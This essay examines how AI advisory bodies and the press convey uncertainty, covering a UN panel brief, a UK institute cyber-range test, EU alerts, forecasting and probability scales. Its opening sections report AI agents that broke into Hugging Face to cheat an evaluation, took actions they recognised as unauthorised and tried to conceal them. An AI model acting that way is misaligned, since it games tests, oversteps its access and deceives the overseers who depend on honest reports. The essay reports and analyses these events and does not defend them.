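Some of the material in rapid publications is close to pure observation. Cooperativa's *ONU alerta* (2026), a Chilean news report, quotes the panel as saying that the agents identified certain actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning, and that the record of their behaviour shows they took those actions anyway and tried to conceal them. Anyone with access to the records could check this.

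The agents' goal is harder to establish. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage in which the panel writes that the agents collectively pursued a goal their developers had not assigned, cheating on an evaluation. But Hindustan Times reports that they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their test. If so, the aim of scoring well may have come from OpenAI, and the agents may have chosen only how to pursue it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as the developers intended. In its brief, the panel discusses reward hacking as a behaviour that training can produce.

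An official would respond differently to the two explanations. If the scoring caused the trouble, developers can try to write tests that are harder to cheat, but better tests will not be enough if training gives agents goals that nobody chose. In the press release, the panel writes that current training methods can lead agents to "adopt goals of their own". That wording favours the more alarming explanation without marking it as an inference.

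Bengio's statement in the same release has a similar problem. He says that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it came together this summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents broke into real systems, but they did so during OpenAI's own training and tests. A reader could easily think he meant a product that customers were already using.

### From "leaves open" to "is unravelling"

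The press release contains both the most careful and the least careful sentences about the brief. The most careful is that the brief "does not predict severe loss of control". Just above it, the panel writes that the incident "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them, and then adds the least careful sentence: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling."

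The second sentence answers a question that the first leaves open, so it is not just a simpler version. It is also hard to reconcile with what the panel calls the immediate lesson, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. A failure to use basic safeguards does not show that they have stopped working. The panel's deeper worry, about agents that plan around safeguards, is serious, but it mainly concerns agents more capable than these. "May not hold for more capable agents" would have been just as simple.

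Of eight news reports on the brief in English, Spanish and Arabic, seven used the stronger wording, "unravelling" or a translation of it. The eight are not a systematic sample, and some copied from others. The UN's own news service opened its story, which also appeared as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), with the claim that current firewalls are "unravelling". The panel's press release had not mentioned firewalls, which are devices for filtering network traffic. dpa-AFX repeated the opening almost word for word. Common Dreams put the word in its headline, Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* used it in a subheading, and El Balad's *لجنة أممية تحذر من تراجع فاعلية ضوابط الذكاء الاصطناعي* used it in the first paragraph. Hindustan Times attributed the "unravelling" sentence to "the report", although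 the wording comes from the press release.

Neither the dpa-AFX nor the Legit.ng story includes the statement that the brief makes no prediction. Asharq Al-Awsat's *لجنة علمية عالمية تؤكد أخطار الذكاء الاصطناعي* includes both that statement and the "unravelling" line, but its opening sentence makes a stronger claim than either. Cooperativa quotes the brief instead of the "unravelling" line, but its headline is also stronger than anything the panel wrote.

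| Cautious wording in the press release | Wording in the news |
|---|---|
| The incident "leaves open" whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can plan around them. | Current firewalls are "unravelling" (Global Issues). |
| AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security. | AI safety must be treated as a matter of collective global security (Hindustan Times). |
| Stopping the incident is "no assurance" that humans can reliably keep agents under control. | The incident is evidence that humans cannot keep such technology under control (Asharq Al-Awsat). |
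| The brief "does not predict severe loss of control". | The hack reflects a loss of control of AI (Cooperativa, in the headline). |

The third row contains the most serious change. Having no assurance that an untested parachute will open is not evidence that it will fail. The panel had already moved slightly in that direction itself. On its web page, it writes that stopping the agents does not demonstrate that humans will retain control over "more capable agents", while in its press release it says there is no assurance that humans can keep agents under control "today".

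Several panel members spoke more carefully on the day of the launch. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* quotes Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, as saying the truth is more nuanced than either killer robots or no problem. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", on which experts still disagree. He also warned that people who shout invite others to shout back.

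Two days later, Bengio told the UN Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). An ambassador who hears the panel's co-chair describe the same incident in the same week may not know which statements are the panel's findings and which are his own views. A scientist is entitled to stronger opinions than a committee of 40 can agree on, but Bengio could have made this clear by saying at the start in what capacity he was speaking.

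### The February judgement and the September brief

In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report stated that current AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Seven months later, the UN panel announced that the key risk factors for loss of control had occurred together in a real incident. Since Bengio helps lead both groups, an official would reasonably ask whether he and his colleagues had changed their minds.

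The press release and the panel's web summary of the brief do not mention the February statement. The panel presents the brief as building on its own July report and leaves readers to work out how the brief relates to the earlier judgement.

The two statements may be compatible because they use different definitions. The Safety Report defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The panel defines it as a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. OpenAI's agents clearly did not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people stopped them. The case is less clear under the panel's definition, because the activity ran from May to July and people did not reliably constrain it during that time.

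The technology may also have changed. The Safety Report's evidence ended in early December 2025, and Hindustan Times reports that the agents in the incident ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. "Current systems" in February therefore meant older systems than those in the incident. The February judgement may also have been too reassuring even when it was made, because nobody had looked hard enough. If the definition changed, the official has learned nothing new about the danger; if the models improved, the danger is growing; and if the earlier judgement was wrong, the official should trust the next reassurance less. The brief could have included a sentence stating which of these explanations the panel believed, or that the panel did not know.

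### The UK institute's Zero Energy report

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems practise attacks. Unlike the panel, the institute was describing a test it had run itself. The range, called Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute told the models to gain administrative control over the research systems, but gave them no hints and planted no route for them to find.

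Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. Its twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Publishing the interrupted run lets readers see that the institute did not quietly drop a failure.

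Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence, but they do not establish a 100% success rate. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still win 12 runs in a row about 5% of the time. All the runs also took place on the same network, so they show how consistently the models can solve Zero Energy but provide little evidence about how the models would perform on other networks.

The institute misconfigured a router when it set up the range, so the models could reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. They still had no login details. In the institute's words, quoted by Mathur, the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The result therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not how well they would break in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

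It could instead have corrected the error and repeated the test before publishing. Twelve new runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would have cost about $2,000 in model use, at the median of $168 a run, so money was probably not the obstacle. But repairing the network and checking the new results would have taken staff time and delayed the warning. Publishing with the error disclosed seems reasonable, because readers can adjust the claim themselves.

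The institute also disclosed other conditions. Most made the task easier than a real attack, but not all of them did.

| Disclosed condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| The institute turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. | Easier than for a member of the public using the released models |
| Automated defences ran, but no security team watched or responded. | Easier than against a well-staffed company |
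| One Windows protection was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. | Easier than against a fully updated network |
| The router error opened internal systems. | Easier than an attack from outside |
| The models had limited budgets and no human partner. | Harder than for a well-funded attacker who steers the model |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or ageing equipment. | Unclear, because real networks have more defences and also more weak points |

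Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. This is true under the test's conditions, since more money or better tools could only help. But the models might do worse against a real company, where a security team could notice the intrusion and stop it. A reader told only that the result is a "minimum" could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about their own network.

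Engadget also reports that the institute wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said that it had expected the range to hold for much longer. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, the institute had revised its forecasts upwards all year and progress still exceeded them. If forecasters repeatedly miss in the same direction, their next revision probably needs to be larger than feels natural. Readers can draw that lesson only because the institute made a prediction that could be proved wrong.

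News reports conveyed these limits much better than they had the UN panel's. Mathur opens with the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. CursDeGuvernare explains that the results show what the models could do with access to internal systems, and Help Net Security lists nearly every condition. Engadget mentions the disabled safeguards but omits the setup error, and writes that the model "broke in on the first try". Journalists may have reported the institute's limits better because they were concrete. It is easier to report that a router was misconfigured than to explain that a paper neither predicts an event nor treats the uncertainty as reassuring.

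The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice based on the test in a companion post the same day. In it, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, called the result "a significant step up" but warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-defended organisation. He also described another conclusion, about the newest models' abilities, as possible, "perhaps likely", which could mean anything from a small chance to a good one. A rough percentage, or a plain statement that he could not give one, would have been more useful to a company deciding how much to spend on defence.

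A forecast about open-weight models is similarly vague. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute expects these models may reach comparable abilities in 2027. Because of the "may", no outcome in 2027 could prove the forecast wrong, which makes it less informative than the institute's failed prediction about Zero Energy.

### Qualified alerts in the EU

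Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the EU panel can issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk", a legal category that brings extra duties for the developer. The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

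"Reason to suspect" sets a standard for the evidence without specifying a probability. An expert who saw specific signs of a grave danger could arguably have reason to suspect it even if they put the chance that it was real at 10%. A low standard makes sense because the alert only starts an inquiry. But a newspaper could easily report the alert as a finding that the model is dangerous, and the developer's customers might leave before the inquiry begins.

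Article 90 requires the alert to contain at least a contact point at the model's developer, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself. The facts and the reasons roughly correspond to observation and inference. The article does not require a likelihood, a level of confidence or an evidence cut-off, and has no provision for correcting or withdrawing an alert.

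It also does not require the panel to report how its members voted. Under the simple-majority rule, which the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on scientific panel of experts* had recommended, 31 votes are enough to issue an alert if all 60 experts take part. The AI Office might reasonably treat an alert that 29 experts opposed differently from a unanimous one, but it would learn of the split only if the panel chose to mention it.

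Suppose the panel wanted to issue an alert about GPT-6.2 Astra and cited Zero Energy as evidence. It could truthfully write that the model had taken over a hardened network in all 12 runs, but this would mislead the regulator unless the panel added that the model's safeguards were disabled and that it started inside the network. The panel would also be inferring an EU-level risk from a small British simulation, and would have to defend that inference with evidence about European networks and about who can use the model without its safeguards.

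No alert appears to have become public since the panel was appointed in June 2026, but some may have been issued, because Article 90 does not require anyone to publish them. A developer could receive a demand for documents while the public and other developers with similar models never learn which facts prompted it.

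## When a projection is a forecast and when it is a scenario

The UK institute's failed prediction about Zero Energy was a forecast. It had no conditions, so a single successful model was enough to prove it wrong. Most published statements about the future of AI depend on conditions, which the writers do not always state.

### Three claims about the same outcome

Let Y stand for an outcome, such as an AI system completing month-long software tasks two years from now, and A for a set of assumptions, such as steady growth in computing power. A forecast gives P(Y), the probability of the outcome. A projection gives P(Y given A), the probability of the outcome if the assumptions hold. A scenario implies only that A and Y can occur together, meaning that P(A and Y) is above zero.

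Suppose an advisory body projects a 90% chance of month-long tasks if computing power keeps growing, and that the chance of such growth is 30%. The outcome then has a probability of at least 27%, because 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It could be as high as 97%, if systems were certain to get there by some other route whenever growth stopped. To narrow that gap, somebody has to estimate what happens without the growth. The general rule is:

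P(Y) = sum over A of P(Y given A) × P(A)

The cases in the sum must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. The OECD's four scenarios overlap and leave some possibilities out. A projection supplies one factor in one term of the sum, and it becomes a forecast only once every case has a probability.

A projection of Y that assumes A is close to a forecast when A is almost certain, because P(Y given A) and P(Y) are then nearly equal. This is true of a projection of how many 18-year-olds a country will have in ten years, since the children have already been born, but little about frontier AI is that certain.

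The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote a proper projection in its July report, except that it gave no date: if the present rate of improvement continues, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. The panel was less careful in its chapter on the science of AI. There it lists self-improving agents among "possible" long-term trajectories, but in the chapter's opening takeaway it describes the field as advancing towards "ultimately, self-improving systems", which someone who reads only the takeaway would take as a forecast.

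### From doubling times to a forecast

As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of completing a task from the time a human expert needs to do it. The 50% time horizon is METR's term for the task length at which that chance is one half.

Suppose the best system has a 50% horizon of eight hours today. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach 64 hours after one year and 512 after two. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach about 26 hours after one year and about 86 after two. All four figures are projections and should be stated with their assumptions. "AI will manage 512-hour tasks in two years" is a forecast, and the arithmetic does not support it. The range "86 to 512 hours" only shows the results of two assumptions, so it is not a forecast range.

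A statistical interval can mislead in the same way. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit for the period since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158. Starting from eight hours, a doubling time of 104 days gives roughly 1,040 hours after two years, and 158 days gives roughly 200. The interval measures how well the data determine the past rate and makes no allowance for a change in that rate, so 200 to 1,040 hours is not a 95% range for the future.

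To make a forecast, the body first needs a checkable outcome, such as a horizon of at least 160 hours (four working weeks) in two years. It then assigns probabilities to the two rates and to a third case that covers everything else. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Case | Horizon after two years | Probability of the case | Chance of 160 hours or more in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
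| Doubling about every four months | 512 hours | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Doubling about every seven months | 86 hours | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| The trend breaks | Unknown | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| All cases | | 100% | | 53% |

None of the chances in the fourth column is 0% or 100%, because "about" is imprecise and the measurements contain errors. The forecast is 53%. A reader who thinks a break is twice as likely, and subtracts the extra 20 percentage points from the probability of the four-month case, gets 40%. Publishing the table makes it easy to see which probabilities that reader disagrees with.

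Averaging the hours instead would be a mistake, because the average of the two trends, weighted 50 to 30, is about 350 hours, which neither trend produces.

The third case has to allow for the trend either slowing down or speeding up. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasons for that acceleration.

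METR prefers an exponential curve to one that levels off because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also notes that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The smooth record so far is therefore only weak evidence against a later slowdown.

People have put probabilities on these rates. In March 2026, users of a play-money betting site gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be below four and a half months, and a 5% chance that it would exceed seven (Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*). The question concerned the trend as fitted at the end of 2026, so an adviser could not copy these probabilities directly into a forecast for 2028.

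In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, explains each step of turning a trend projection into a forecast. The long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because the recent pace might be faster than that trend, and put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40. The forecast was too low.

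### Assumptions hidden in the starting point

The figure of "eight hours today" is uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR had measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The eight-hour figure could therefore be as low as 3.5 hours or as high as 18, and the 512-hour projection as low as about 220 hours or as high as about 1,180.

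The projection also treats every doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute ones. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

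OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 35% of its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, up from 13% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that extrapolating METR's chart, which is based on test tasks, greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. The tasks and the settings differ too much for OpenAI's figures to refute METR's measurements.

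### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate scientists had this argument a generation earlier. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century and gave none of them a probability. Stephen Schneider of Stanford University objected in *Nature* in May 2001 that anyone who wants to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the scenarios.

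Schneider's side has a strong practical argument. A government deciding how high to build a sea wall cannot prepare equally for 40 futures. If the experts give no probabilities, officials will supply their own, even though they know less about the subject. The experts have also already judged likelihood to some extent by leaving out futures they considered absurd.

The first argument against assigning probabilities is that emissions depend on what governments decide. Telling a government there is a 30% chance that it will cut emissions doesn't help it decide whether it should. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* adds that scenarios help with systems that are inherently unpredictable or poorly understood. Some of the uncertainty comes from things nobody has thought to include, which the IPCC considers impossible to quantify even in principle. Nobody can therefore write the complete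 list of cases that the formula above needs.

Many researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on how the system works or which outcomes are possible. Suppose one group of experts puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 5% and another puts it at 60%. Neither group believes the average, 32.5%, and publishing it alone would hide the disagreement, which is the most important fact. A ministry may not need an agreed number to act. For example, it can require companies to report incidents if doing so is worthwhile at both 5% and 60%.

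That reply fails when the best decision changes at some probability between 5% and 60%, as it might for a ban on large training runs. The ministry then needs to know who holds which estimate and why, and a set of scenarios without probabilities hides this as much as the average does. Publishing both estimates seems better than either. The argument from choice is sound, but it applies only to the ministry's own decision. Advisers can treat that decision as a condition, giving P(Y given a ban) and P(Y given no ban), and still estimate how chip supply or foreign companies will develop.

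### How a high scenario became "business as usual"

People have treated a scenario as a forecast even when it came without a probability. RCP8.5 is a later climate pathway that its developers built as a very-high-emissions scenario, but scientists and journalists widely described it as "business as usual" (Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium, 2021). Calling it that suggests that its assumptions will hold unless somebody acts, which amounts to setting their probability, P(A), close to one without estimating it.

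Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome and argued that more realistic baselines would improve policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann objected within hours. His response, *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (Mann, 2020), linked their commentary to an earlier article by Hausfather. That article had put the likely warming from continued fossil-fuel burning at about 3°C, compared with the usual range of 3 to 5°C.

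Another group defended RCP8.5 on the grounds that it tracked cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Hausfather and Peters answered that, by the same test, two newer scenarios with lower emissions fitted the near term much better. The defenders maintained their position in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters: RCP8.5 is neither problematic nor misleading* (Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy, 2020). Near-term fit could not establish how likely the pathway was for 2100, because pathways that run close together for 15 years can separate widely over the next 80, just as a curve that later levels off can look exponential at first.

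RCP8.5 is most defensible as a reasonable worst case, for instance when an engineer is designing a dam. But it is misleading to subtract the damage under a climate policy from the damage under RCP8.5 and present the difference as the policy's expected benefit.

The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt was content to drop the phrase "business as usual" but did not find the change very substantive (*BAU wow wow*, 2020). That is a fair view for a modeller, because renaming a scenario does not change the model's output. The name matters more to officials, who may have to rely on it alone to decide how much weight to give a scenario.

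After METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz worried in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as "a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". He put the chance of one milestone, a system able to fully automate AI research, at somewhat under 50% for that year, which is high enough to plan for but still less likely than not.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

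Each detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. A flood caused by an earthquake cannot be more likely than a flood from any cause, because the second category includes the first. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* how readily people break this rule, and called the error the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem describes an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. In another group, 56% still chose the narrower statement when offered a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error of rating the narrower statement as more probable on a rating scale.

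Advisory bodies should worry more about the experiments with forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension.

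| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause added |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | Suspension of US–Soviet relations: 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | 30% fall in US oil consumption: 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall: 0.36% |
| Students | Flood in North America that drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowns over 1,000: 3.1% |

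The figures are geometric means. Adding an invasion more than tripled the estimate, when it should have lowered it.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect Y is given its cause A, P(Y given A), than how likely both are together, P(A and Y). The first probability is higher, and it pulls up their estimate of the second. A scenario writer who supplies a convincing cause therefore invites readers to overestimate how likely the cause and effect are together.

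The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed the wider research on such errors. Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that large biases also appear when people judge frequencies instead of probabilities. Others argued that the Linda problem depends on how people interpret ordinary language, since someone might take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. This objection has less force against the forecasting results, because each group saw only one version and had no second statement to contrast it with. Most officials also see only one version of a scenario.

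The same habit can make people underestimate a danger that has many possible causes. A story with six steps, each 80% likely once the previous one has happened, has a 26% chance of coming true. A safeguard that can fail in ten unrelated ways, each with a 3% chance, also has a 26% chance of failing in at least one of them, but the story will probably sound more likely than the list of small faults. An advisory body that tells one detailed story about losing control of an AI agent may therefore lead readers to overrate that route and underrate all the others combined. Stating the broader outcome next to the story, such as "an agent escapes its test environment by any route", would help, particularly if the body gives a probability only for the broader outcome.

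### What can be scored afterwards

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advisory body gives five events an 80% chance each, and four of them happen. Each event that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the one that did not scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is 0.16. The average would have been 0.20 if the body had said 100% every time, and 0.25 if it had said 50% every time.

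Because the score squares each error, a forecaster who thinks an event is 80% likely gets the best expected score by reporting 80%, and gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The score also depends on how hard the questions are, so two bodies' averages are comparable only if they forecast the same events.

A projection can be scored if its assumptions came true, or if someone can rerun the model with the real conditions. Reason's *Worst-Case 'Climate Porn' Is Counterproductive to Addressing Real Climate Change* describes a study in which researchers entered actual emissions into early climate models, which then reproduced the temperature trend of the past three decades fairly well. This separates errors in the physics from wrong guesses about emissions. The 512-hour projection cannot be tested this way. If the horizon doubles every four months, eight hours must become 512 in two years,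 so only the assumed doubling rate can turn out to be wrong.

Scenarios can hardly be scored, though critics often try by comparing the worst case with what happened, as they did with pandemic planning scenarios. It is more useful for reviewers to check whether each step in a scenario was possible and whether the set of scenarios left out the kind of event that occurred.

Even a numerical forecast can't be scored if nobody can measure the outcome. The 53% forecast above can be scored only if someone can tell a 160-hour horizon from an 86-hour one, and METR's warning began at 16 hours. METR's researchers acknowledge the wider problem in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Manifold's market allowed for this with a rule that the result could come from a new set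 of METR tasks if it was a clear successor of comparable difficulty. An advisory body could add a similar sentence to each forecast to explain who will measure the outcome and what happens if the test changes.

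## Written rules for stating likelihood and confidence

Advisory bodies more often write "likely" than a figure such as "53%", though the figure is harder to misread. Climate scientists, intelligence analysts and food-safety experts have therefore written rules for matching such words to numbers and for rating the evidence behind a forecast.

American intelligence agencies adopted their rules for expressing uncertainty after a serious mistake in their October 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The search for those weapons after the invasion found nothing. The National Intelligence University lists the assessment among those that used the language of confidence without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well analysts express uncertainty, and a directive on the subject followed in 2007.

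### Four scales for the same words

The current American rules are Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its director approved them again in June 2023 (ODNI web page, *IC Analytic Standards*). British analysts use the "Probability Yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food risks, adapted its scale from the IPCC's. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) explains how EFSA's experts should use it.

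| IPCC | US intelligence | UK intelligence | EFSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain: 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to under 100% | Almost certain: 99–100% |
| Extremely likely: 95–100% | – | – | Extremely likely: 95–99% |
| Very likely: 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | Very likely: 90–95% |
| Likely: 66–100% | Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% | Likely: 66–90% |
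| More likely than not: over 50% | – | – | More likely than not: over 50% |
| About as likely as not: 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Unlikely: 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | Unlikely: 10–33% |
| Very unlikely: 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Very unlikely: 5–10% |
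| Extremely unlikely: 0–5% | – | – | Extremely unlikely: 1–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Almost impossible: 0–1% |

American and British intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists and food-safety experts call it "about as likely as not". A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the climate and food-safety scales. If the EU's AI panel used EFSA's food-safety scale and the UK AI Security Institute used the British intelligence scale, both could estimate a 60% chance but seem to disagree because they described it in different words.

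The IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so an author who puts the chance at 99% can truthfully write "likely", and the reader learns only that the chance is at least 66%. EFSA's main ranges do not overlap, and its "likely" excludes anything above 90%. The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 77%, or exactly 50%, has no term for it. The gaps probably show that the limits are approximate, but the lack of a term for an even chance is awkward.

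Benford and colleagues require EFSA's experts to print the probability range every time they use a likelihood term, as in "Likely (66–90% probability)", and forbid them from using the term for any other range. American analysts do not have to print the percentages. EFSA's rule would suit AI reports best, because journalists often quote a single sentence, and they are more likely to include a range in brackets than a scale printed elsewhere in the report.

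### Rating the evidence

Mastrandrea and colleagues ask IPCC chapter teams to first judge the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, and to call it limited, medium or robust. The team then rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both ratings, on a five-level scale from very low to very high. There is no fixed conversion, so two teams could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings, and each must explain its choice in the chapter.

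IPCC authors assess likelihood after confidence, and only for some findings. They can state the probability of an event if their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave the confidence unstated. An informed reader can therefore infer from an IPCC "likely" with no stated confidence that the evidence is good, but most readers will not know this. Authors who don't know how likely an event is must not write "about as likely as not", since that phrase means a probability of 33 to 66%.

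Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and that new estimates stay too close to old ones. They suggest that each author write down a judgement before the discussion starts. This takes almost no effort and might have helped the UK institute, whose forecasts of AI progress were repeatedly too low.

ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers could easily confuse the two. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule. The directive does not define the levels of confidence. The directive's other rules would be more useful to an AI panel. Analysts must distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, explain what follows if an assumption is wrong, and, where appropriate, name developments that would change their judgements. They must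 also state whether a major judgement differs from what they published before, and point out significant differences between agencies. A similar rule for AI bodies would have required the UN panel to address the Safety Report's February statement in its September brief.

UK government analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Volatility matters a great deal for AI. Analysts add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it. Under the government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, they should also separate judgements that rely on information from those that rely only on assumptions.

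EFSA's experts include their doubts about the evidence in the probability itself, usually by giving a wider range, because EFSA has no separate confidence scale. If they cannot exclude any part of the scale from 0 to 100%, they report that the question is inconclusive. If they can put a probability on most but not all of the uncertainty, they describe the rest in words. Benford and colleagues do not let them call this remainder "minor" or "large", because experts who know that much can adjust the probability instead.

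The rules also apply to urgent assessments, for which Benford and colleagues keep the main steps but allow quicker methods. The experts still define the question, list the uncertainties as they work, agree on a rough probability and describe what it omits. An advisory body writing about an AI incident could do this in an afternoon.

### GRADE and medical evidence

Doctors face a similar problem when deciding how far to trust a group of studies. Many use GRADE, which more than 120 organisations have endorsed or adopted, according to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*. Assessors rate their confidence in the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They rate each outcome, such as strokes or deaths, separately because one trial can measure deaths well but strokes badly.

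Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, start randomised trials at high and other studies at low. The GRADE Working Group's *GRADE Handbook* then gives five reasons for lowering the rating, each by one or two levels:

- Risk of bias: the researchers designed or ran the studies badly.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree.
- Indirectness: the studies measured something other than what the decision-maker needs to know.
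- Imprecision: the data are too few to pin down the size of the effect.
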